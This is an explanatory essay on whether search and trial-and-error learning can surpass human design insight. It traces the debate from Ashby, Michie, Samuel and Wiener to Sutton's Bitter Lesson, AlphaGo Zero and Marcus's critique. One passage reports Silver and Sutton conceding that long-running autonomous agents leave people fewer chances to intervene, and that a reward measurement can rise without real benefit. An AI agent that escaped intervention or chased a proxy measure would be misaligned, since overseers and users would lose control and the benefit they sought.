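# Whether Search and Trial-and-Error Learning Can Exceed the Limits of Human Design Insight

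## What the question asks and which methods it concerns

Search and trial-and-error learning are methods for getting a machine to do a task without telling it how. The designer gives the machine a way to produce attempts and a way to score them, and the machine keeps what scores well. Such programs play board games, improve engineering designs, write code and prove theorems. Because people still build the machine and choose how it scores attempts, the question is whether its results can go beyond what those people understood, or whether it only reproduces what they put in, faster.

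W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who became one of the best-known figures in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), asked whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. He raised the question in March 1952 as a guest at the ninth Macy conference in New York, one of a series that brought engineers and mathematicians together with psychologists and social scientists. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series lists two talks by him, one on chess-playing machines. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, also lists a longer journal paper from that year with the question as its title.

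Ashby asked whether a machine could "outplay" its designer by showing better judgement than the designer had. He set aside victories that come just from examining more continuations than a person has time for. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already allowed that a machine "might well defeat the program designer".

Ashby's argument starts from a designer who is a mediocre player. Any rules he writes for choosing good moves will contain his own misjudgements. If he thinks giving up a queen is always a blunder, his rules will exclude the occasional brilliant sacrifice along with the blunders. A 1951 entry in the index to Ashby's notebooks, ashby.info's *Chess*, similarly notes that eliminating wrong moves "may eliminate too much". A machine confined to these rules will therefore never play the best moves, and the designer cannot add them,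 because he does not know which they are. Ashby proposed generating moves at random, so that the designer's judgement would not filter them. Most random moves are terrible, but the machine can use the results of games to sort them, since even a poor player recognises checkmate. It keeps the ways of playing that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses, and after enough games it may hold a strategy its designer could not have written.

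Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer and a regular at the conferences, objected that randomness adds no information. A noisy vacuum tube contains no information about chess, so wiring one into a chess machine cannot add any. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the statistician Leonard Savage had made a similar objection a year earlier, when Donald MacKay suggested that automata might use random strategies to reason inductively. Savage held that randomness adds nothing and can only make problem-solving less efficient.

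Whether systematic or random search is more efficient depends on the problem. Turing (1950) gives the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who tries 51, then 52, and so on reaches the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt, while random draws that may repeat would take 149 attempts on average. This example favors Savage, but Turing's point was that a systematic search may first have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions, and that random search does better where satisfactory solutions are plentiful, as he thought they were in learning. Bigelow's objection is more fundamental, and it is hard to see how he could be wrong about the random source alone. If the machine improves, the improvement has to come from something else, and the only other candidate in Ashby's design is the results of the games.

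### Three senses of "exceed"

Ashby's question runs together several things that a machine might do, and much of the later disagreement comes from people answering different ones.

The plainest sense of "exceed" is *performance*, which means doing the task better than the designers can. A pocket calculator does long division faster and more accurately than the engineer who designed it. Nobody finds this troubling, because people supplied the method and the calculator only carries it out. Whose performance is the standard also matters. Ashby's designer was a mediocre chess player, and outplaying him is much easier than outplaying the world champion.

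*Novelty* means finding something no human had found. Ashby's other example from 1952, the homeostat, is a modest case. It was a set of four interacting electrical boxes that changed its own internal settings until four needles came to rest at the centre. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) explains that he supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without foreseeing in detail which would work. The combination the machine settled on was new in the sense that nobody had chosen it beforehand. It offered no advantage in performance, since an engineer could presumably have steadied the needles just as well.

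*Independence* means reaching a result without human knowledge. Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) describes a machine he built that learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) from the results of its own games. It also describes a computer version, in which both players were learners, that reached near-expert play. Neither had any expert's games to copy. But most children work out that the game always ends in a draw when both sides play carefully, so neither version could discover anything new or surpass the best human players. The usual example of a system that combines independence with superhuman performance is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games.

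Independence is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it comes in degrees. Michie built in the rules and the fact that a board turned on its side is the same position. Every system anyone has made contains such built-in knowledge, meaning whatever the designers fix before learning starts. Turing raised a related difficulty about novelty when he answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied that no one can be sure their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, so people would also fail a test of originality that required owing nothing to anyone.

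### The methods in one small game

Michie's machine is simple enough to show nearly all the methods at work. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and it always moves first. It has a matchbox for each of the 287 essentially different positions it can face, and each box holds coloured beads, with one colour for each square it might play. To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front gives the square. Together, the boxes' contents are the machine's *policy*, its rule for choosing what to do. Like most policies in this field, it assigns probabilities to actions.

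Each game ends with a *reward*, a number that measures how well the learner did. In the machine's first tournament, Michie added three beads of the chosen colour to every box it had used in a win, added one after a draw, and took one away after a defeat. The box for the opening move starts with four beads in each of three colours, for corner, edge and centre, so each has one chance in three. If the machine opens in the centre, a win raises the centre's share to 7 beads in 15, or 47 per cent, and a defeat cuts it to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. This is *reinforcement learning* (RL), which means learning by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward.

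No one tells the machine which of its moves was the mistake. Michie assumed that later moves are probably more responsible for the result, so he put fewer beads in the later boxes, where the same reward therefore changes the odds more. The boxes for the machine's fourth move hold one bead per colour, so a single defeat there removes a move for good, and Ashby's worry about eliminating too much applies to learning as well as to rules. In two trial runs of the computer version, an opening player that learned against random opposition never became infallible. Michie thought this was almost certainly because the reinforcements were too strong and made the program settle on moves too early.

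A learner can also keep a *value estimate*, a guess at how good each position is that it updates as it plays. Suppose every matchbox had the estimated chance of winning from its position written on the lid, starting at 0.5. If play moves from a position marked 0.5 to one marked 0.8, the learner moves the earlier number part of the way towards the later one, say a tenth, to 0.53. Higher estimates thus spread back towards the opening, and the learner can make these updates before the game ends. Michie's revised program used a related but cruder method. It compared each result with a running average of past results, so a draw counted as a success for a player that usually lost and as a failure for one that usually won.

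*Tree search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In noughts and crosses, a computer can follow every line to the end, since the board can be filled in at most 362,880 orders. In chess it can't, so it stops some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. In *self-play*, a program trains against itself or an earlier version of itself. Michie's computer program played both sides at about a game a second. When both sides learned, it reached near-expert play within a few hundred games, which took only minutes. Self-play supplies an opponent that improves as the learner does, so nobody has to find a human of the right strength.

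These are all ways of learning move by move. *Search* in the broad sense is simpler. It generates many candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. Ashby insisted that generating candidates is the trivial part. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as binary code, spell out a given thirteen-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. He argued that selection is what makes a mathematician, and that it can be amplified. A man who decides which of the two plumbers he knows to call makes a one-bit choice, while the secretary who finds the number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of 15.6 bits. Stating what one wants can therefore be far easier than finding it. But the secretary has an alphabetical directory, and most problems have no comparable index of solutions.

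Without that kind of help, search quickly becomes impractical. Even if each of MENACE's 287 boxes offered only two moves, there would be about 10<sup>86</sup> complete ways to play, far too many to test. Ashby gave the example of a problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each. Testing every combination would take too long at any speed, but if each part can be judged separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which takes a little over a day at one test a second. Much of the skill in this field lies in designing scores that reflect partial success.

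An *evolutionary algorithm* is a search that repeatedly varies the best candidates so far and selects among the results. For the matchboxes, this would mean building fifty complete sets with random beads, playing a tournament, discarding the worst sets, and copying the best with a few beads changed. Each set is kept or discarded as a whole, so a winning set passes on its bad boxes along with its good ones, including boxes it never opened. This wastes information, but the method needs only a final score, so it can be used on things like the shape of an antenna, where there are no separate moves to reward.

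A *language model* is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, which enables it to write. A model that has only learned to predict text, without any reinforcement learning, is a *base model*. Asked for an opening move at noughts and crosses, a base model will tend to name the centre or a corner, because that is what people have written. It resembles a MENACE whose boxes other people have already stocked with beads. Reinforcement learning then works much as it did on the matchboxes. The model writes many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

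This requires a source of reward, and the cleanest is a *checker* (often called a verifier), a program or rule that decides whether an output is correct. In noughts and crosses, it checks for three in a row. For a computer program, it may be a set of tests, and for a formal proof, software that goes through every step. A checker lets designers reward a solution they could not have produced, which is the role checkmate played in Ashby's argument. Many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no such checker.

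### Three positions

There are roughly three current views on how far these methods can go. The most optimistic is that human knowledge does not limit what can be learned from experience, because a learner that learns from the results of its own actions can keep improving after its teachers have nothing left to teach it. A second view is that every such system contains human knowledge in its rules, architecture, data and reward, so part of what looks like the machine's discovery is its designers' work. The third is that the limit depends on the starting point and the feedback. On this view, a learner can surpass its designers, but only if its early attempts sometimes succeed and the reward distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. Turing gave a rough version of this constraint when he wrote that a pupil with no other channel to its teacher can receive no more information than the total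 number of rewards and punishments.

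## The case that learning from experience can pass human limits

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He calls the lesson bitter because it went against the approach researchers favoured.

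### An argument from the price of computation

The argument starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Much more computing power becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Yet researchers tend to work as if the computing power available to them will stay the same, in which case adding what they know about the task would be one of the few ways to improve a program. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton uses a rate of one doubling every eighteen months, or about a hundredfold in ten years. At that rate, hand-written chess knowledge that helps a program as much as a computer ten times faster gives its author a lead of about five years.

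This arithmetic alone doesn't show that designers should leave the knowledge out, since they could keep it and buy the faster computer too. Sutton therefore needs a further premise, that hand-built knowledge eventually stops helping and can even hold back progress. He argues that encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from methods that scale, that they grow attached to their approach, and that the knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make general methods harder to apply. His last premise is that search and learning, by contrast, "seem to scale arbitrarily" as computation grows.

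His first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply with special hardware and software. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game. They said brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Deep Blue outperformed its designers, much as a calculator does. But this is only a limited victory on Ashby's question, because he set aside wins by sheer calculation, and learning played little part in the 1997 program.

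The board game Go followed the same course twenty years later. Learning mattered a good deal there, because programs used self-play to learn how to value positions. Sutton's other examples are speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but have since replaced them with neural networks. But modern speech recognisers learn from huge training sets, so their success is evidence against hand-written rules but doesn't show that a machine can do without human data.

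Sutton is fairly modest about how much this history proves. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he calls the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy. He also says there is never any reason why starting from human knowledge *has* to be bad, only that it has always turned out badly. He describes his own explanation, that people get locked into the approach, as speculation. So the argument's main premise is a generalisation from a handful of fields, without a well-established mechanism to explain it.

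The essay's closing advice is closer to Ashby's argument. Sutton thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space, objects and symmetry, are endlessly complex, and that designers should stop trying to write them down and build in only methods that let a machine discover such things. The researchers Sutton describes built in their beliefs about how they think, which may be no more reliable than the misjudgements Ashby's mediocre chess player put into his rules.

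### Why imitation and human approval run out

With David Silver, a former student who led much of the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, Sutton later extended the argument from rules people write to data people produce. A language model needs no hand-written grammar, but it learns mostly from human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but they doubt that imitation alone can go much further.

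They argue that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system. They also argue that existing data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. That alone doesn't show that a system trained on existing data can't produce them, since human mathematicians have proved new theorems after learning largely from textbooks that didn't contain them. If there is a difference, it must be that the mathematicians could try ideas and find out which were right. Sutton has made roughly this point. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries.

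Silver and Sutton warn that a machine that only copies human reasoning would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", and they illustrate this with the history of physics. A machine trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, which a machine limited to copying their reasoning could not do.

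They conclude that the data must improve as the learner does, and that no fixed procedure for generating examples can ensure this. Self-play meets this requirement, and they see a similar process in AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

A learner that produces its own attempts can still run into a human limit if people decide the reward. Developers commonly train language models by asking a person to judge an answer, or to pick the best of several, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this *prejudgement* and say that relying on it usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling", because the learner cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. For example, if Ashby's designer marked each of the machine's moves instead of writing rules, he would mark down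 the brilliant queen sacrifice along with the blunders, and training would remove it.

However, the ceiling may be well above the rater's own ability, because a rater can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Prejudgement excludes only answers whose merit nobody can see beforehand.

Their alternative is *grounded* reward, a signal from the environment that measures an action's consequences. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results. A program looking for a stronger material could use tensile strength measured in a simulator. Checkmate is also a grounded reward, which is why a weak player could rely on it. People can provide grounded reward too. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after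 reading it is predicting one. The eater's report can therefore reward a recipe that every expert would have rejected.

A machine that maximised one fixed measurement would be of little use to people with different goals. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements according to what the user asks for. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might choose some function of heart rate, sleep and steps, and correct that choice according to how satisfied the user later was. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of autonomous learning, although a measurement can rise without any improvement in what the user cares about. Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted on their own for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking.

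### AlphaGo Zero

The leading evidence for this comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 a DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its designers had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was trained without any human games.

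AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes the current board and the recent moves as input. The network outputs a probability for every move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*, where +1 means a win for the player about to move and −1 means a loss. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves and replies, taking the move with the highest *Q* + *U* at every step. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus that grows with the probability the network gave the move and shrinks as more simulations try it. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it,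 and the program updates the averages along the path back to the start. Promising moves receive more simulations, so the share each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually much better than the network's original probabilities.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1, but the simulations that begin with A keep leading to bad positions. If A ends up with 400 simulations and B with 1,200, the search probabilities are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The program picks its moves according to the search probabilities and plays both sides until the game ends, when the rules determine the winner. For each position it stores the search probabilities **π** and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's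 outputs are from these targets:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.5 and the player lost, the term is 2.25, whereas a forecast of −0.5 would have given only 0.25. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. In the example it is about 1.85 before training and would fall to 0.56 with a perfect match. The last term, scaled by a *c* of only 0.0001, discourages large weights so that the network doesn't just memorise its games. After this training, the network can guess at once what previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and improves on them again.

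Bigelow's objection to Ashby holds here too, since random weights contain no information about Go. The information comes from the rules, which determine the possible moves and the winner. Randomness plays the role Ashby gave it. Silver and colleagues add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program may try any move, and the search can still overrule the bad ones. They also let the program fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Earlier programs had all ruled out such moves, which is a sensible rule of thumb but also the kind of exclusion that worried Ashby.

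AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 in a match played under the time limits of the Lee Sedol games. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

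The program learns from the rules of Go as well as from the results of its games. Its search works out the consequences of the rules in position after position, so every move of every game yields a full set of target probabilities. This extra information answers an objection one could raise, following Turing, that the results of 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes, which is too little to learn much about Go.

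AlphaGo Zero had a better network as well as self-play training, so the 100–0 score does not by itself show that self-play is better than human data. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and compared them on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The designs tested two improvements, both devised by people. A newer type of network added more than 600 points, and using one network for both moves and forecasts added about another 600.

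A better test keeps the network design the same and changes what it learns from. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the expert's next move. It predicted the expert's move in 60.4 per cent of KGS positions held back for testing, better than any earlier published system. It also predicted professionals' moves and the results of their games better than AlphaGo Zero did, and it played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

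This result is consistent with the argument about imitation, since a network trained to match experts gets full credit for copying their mistakes and none for avoiding them. But the experiment changed more than the source of the games. The human-trained network learned from a fixed collection, while AlphaGo Zero kept generating new and better games. Silver and Sutton would probably not consider this a flaw, since they recommend data that improve with the learner. The experiment also leaves open what happens when a program starts from human games and then continues by self-play.

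A comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer to answering that question. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its designers first trained it on human games and gave it hand-made descriptions of the board. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. Silver and colleagues compared it with a second version of AlphaGo Zero, which had a larger network and trained for about 40 days on 29 million self-play games. Each program had five seconds a move.

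| Player | Elo rating | Learned from human games? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan (the 2015 version) | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No |

In a separate match with two hours a side, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. That fits the bitter lesson, but AlphaGo Master differed in several ways, including its hand-made inputs and its use of quick simulated games to help judge positions, so the match can't show whether learning from human games held it back. AlphaGo Master was also far better than any human, so human games did not limit it to human level once it went on to learn from its own play, even if they would limit a program that only imitated them. The bottom row of the table shows that the 40-day network loses more than 2,100 points without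 lookahead, so much of its strength depends on searching during play, even after all that learning.

The clearest evidence of novelty comes from *joseki*, the standard sequences of corner moves in Go. Silver and colleagues list five professional joseki that AlphaGo Zero played during training. At 10 hours the program favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours it most often played an invasion common among professionals, and it later favoured a variation of that invasion that, according to Silver and colleagues, was previously unknown. In its games as a whole, the program captured stones greedily at three hours, like a human beginner, but by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once.

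AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of sequences that human players use is good evidence that it learned independently, because nobody had shown it those sequences. The rediscovery also suggests that human players had got a fair amount right. But the program learned things in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about the "ladder", a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in its training.

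Silver and colleagues list the limits of the program's independence. It had perfect knowledge of the rules and a scoring method that works even for unfinished positions. Its network took in the board as a 19-by-19 image, and its training procedure used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board leaves the game unchanged. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes such ingredients, especially the tree search, as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that programs of this kind mastered closed problems with exact rewards in a simulator but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

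### Language models and the big world

Language models handle open-ended problems, and many of their developers consider them the bitter lesson's greatest success. But Sutton told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of it. They improved enormously as developers added computation, which fits the lesson. But they learned from the finite supply of text people had written on the internet, and he expects that dependence to hold them back eventually.

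His more basic complaint, he told Patel, is that a language model learns from examples of a situation and what a person did in it. It can predict what someone would say, but its training gives it no way to judge whether that was the right thing to say. For a reinforcement learner, the right action is the one that leads to more reward, so it can test what people have told it and drop what turns out to be false.

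Patel answered that imitation could supply the starting point, because a model that has read a great deal gets some answers right from the beginning, and reinforcement learning can build on those. He noted that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from observation. This is a significant concession, because if a language model with a checker has a real goal in mathematics, the complaint about missing goals applies to base models and to tasks without a good reward, but not to language models in general. In their essay, Silver and Sutton already treat reinforcement learning on language models as a possible beginning of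 the era of experience.

Sutton's remaining objection is that language models stop learning. Once developers release a model, it can use what people tell it during a conversation, but its weights stay fixed. Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, told Sequoia Capital that he accepts training on human data beforehand but objects to not letting the model learn afterwards.

This argument rests on what Sutton and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. It must be, because it contains many other agents, and two equally complex minds could not fully model each other. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations, and it does best to fit them to the part of the world it is in. People in a new job, for example, become useful by getting to know their particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have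 fully taught them in advance.

Ashby's designer fell short because he judged chess badly, but in a big world even a designer with perfect judgement would fall short, because there is too much to specify. The size of the world is a strong reason to let machines keep learning, but a weaker reason to expect them to surpass people, since the world is too big for machines too. Sutton is also optimistic because a digital agent can start with a copy of what another has learned, while every child has to learn about the world from scratch.

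Sutton and Javed apply the same reasoning to synthetic data, the artificial examples that AI companies generate to supplement human writing. Sutton calls it "a big mistake". Javed says someone has to decide which examples are good, which makes the system depend on human experts again. Synthetic data can't help a drone learn to navigate by echoes, like a bat, until an expert has worked out what the data should contain, but the drone could learn from its own flights. Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match real roads. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

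By that standard, AlphaGo Zero had an easy task, because the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator. Sutton is aware of this. He told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field has learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he suspected he was forgetting a counterexample. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, is a counterexample because it plans with a model it has learned. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from concepts that the system has discovered for itself.

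Learning a model would also ease Turing's worry about how little information rewards and punishments contain. When Patel asked whether reward could teach an agent everything it needs to know on the job, Sutton said it doesn't have to. An agent also sees what follows from each action and can learn from every wrong prediction. Reward is a small but crucial part of the information it receives.

### Two companies

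Both men have now left their employers to pursue the idea. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, this was the largest first funding round in European history. The company's aim is stricter than anything in the essay Silver wrote with Sutton. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing as investors, describe a "superlearner" meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. If it worked, it would extend what AlphaGo Zero achieved in Go to knowledge in general.

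Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company. Sutton seems to have become more critical of existing methods. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

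The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. When a neural network learns from one new example at a time, each update tends to damage what it learned earlier. Sutton believes this can be solved. He would give every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change and old knowledge is preserved. He would also keep adding units with random weights to the network and let ordinary training separate the useful ones from the rest. Ashby proposed the same process of random generation followed by selection, but Sutton would put it inside the learner. The abstract of a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*, adds that the agent should keep forming its own abstractions and setting itself smaller tasks based on them.

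Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology because storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sequoia has a stake in both companies and co-led an investment of undisclosed size in Oak Lab that Javed announced in November.

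Neither company appears to have published research results by early December 2026. The news about them concerns money, staff and, in Ineffable's case, a computing agreement with Google Cloud. Sutton hopes to have much better methods for continual learning within a couple of years. Javed warns that performance will almost certainly get worse before it gets better, because a new kind of algorithm won't match the established ones at first. He thinks the large AI companies are too committed to their products to accept an initial drop in performance.

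## The case that human knowledge stays inside the system

The opposing view is that a machine can only return what people have put into it, so a learning machine depends on its designers' knowledge no matter how long it learns. Two men with direct experience of the subject debated this in *Science* in 1960.

### A dispute over a checkers program

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, began the exchange in May with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which made them both effective and dangerous, and he rejected the popular belief that machines can't be original because they return only what went into them. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener allowed that people can probably understand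 any machine they build, given enough time, but they may understand it only after it has finished acting.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the program, disagreed in a reply in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as saying that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The version in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary".

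Samuel's statement is surprising because his own *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) says that a computer can learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who programmed it. But that program started with human knowledge that Samuel had put in.

The program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. The score is a weighted sum of *terms*, each a number measuring one feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each one mattered, or even whether a high value was good or bad. Suppose the program scores a position at 10, but a move later, looking ahead from the new position, it gets 20. The first score was presumably too low, so the program shifts weight towards the terms that had raised it and away from those that had lowered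 it. If a term is repeatedly the one least correlated with these corrections, the program replaces it with one from the reserve. During self-play, one side adjusts its weights while the other keeps its own fixed, and if the learning side wins, the other side copies its weights.

In its first test, which lasted 28 games, Samuel's program played extremely poorly for the first seven. By the last seven, it was approaching what his human testers called "a better-than-average player", but it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

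Samuel's own knowledge remained in the program. He supplied the terms it used to score positions, and he kept one further term, the advantage in pieces, outside the learning. If that term's sign were reversed, he explains, the program would only learn to play better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. Without a fixed term, it might have settled on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. A score based on those would always agree with the later score, so the program would have had nothing to correct and would have learned nothing about checkers.

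He would have liked the program to invent its own terms, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so. He could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, so he left them off the list. If a position's strength depended on one of these concepts, and no combination of the other terms captured it, the program would misjudge the position however long it trained. Ashby had pointed out the same limit in rules that a designer writes.

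The program's reputation soon exceeded its playing strength. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led development of Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey had not yet won the state title, and he lost after a bad blunder in a position that Chinook evaluated as a draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program, which had outplayed Samuel himself, played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

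In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener concedes that the designer had built in the machine's intelligence "in one sense", but argues that he need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel, the designer, had foreseen them, he should have been able to beat the machine easily, yet it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel, who was no expert, then took some instruction, practised, and could win again.

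The defeats alone don't prove Wiener's point, because a program that never learns can also beat its author by calculating further ahead than he can. The program's improvement over the 28 games is better evidence. It looked ahead by the same rules throughout, so the improvement must have come from the weights, which nobody had chosen.

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) complains of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and objects to blaming the computer for human failings. His main point seems to have been that machines have no will of their own, while Wiener's was that designers cannot foresee what their machines will do. They can both be right, since Samuel's program had only the goals he gave it but still found a way of playing that he could not have written down.

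### What Marcus finds inside AlphaGo Zero

Gary Marcus made the modern version of Samuel's argument about a far stronger program. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. "Innate" means present before learning starts, in an animal or a machine. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. Marcus adds that *a* can never be zero, since every learner must generalise in some way and no single way is best for all problems.

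Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa* (as a blank slate). Marcus replies that its designers gave it a great deal, including the tree search, which contributes to both *a* and *r*. They gave the network *convolution*, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board, so it doesn't have to learn a shape separately in each place. They also supplied the rules, the structure of the board, and a procedure that uses the board's rotations and reflections. DeepMind's researchers left that procedure out when the program's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, because they knew that a rotated chess position, unlike a rotated Go position, is not equivalent to the original. Most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors knew Go well. One, Fan Hui, had been European champion, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo.

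The dispute is partly about words, since Silver and colleagues had disclosed the main human knowledge built into the system. "Without human knowledge" is a fair description if it means without human games or advice about strategy, but not if it means that the designers needed to know nothing about Go.

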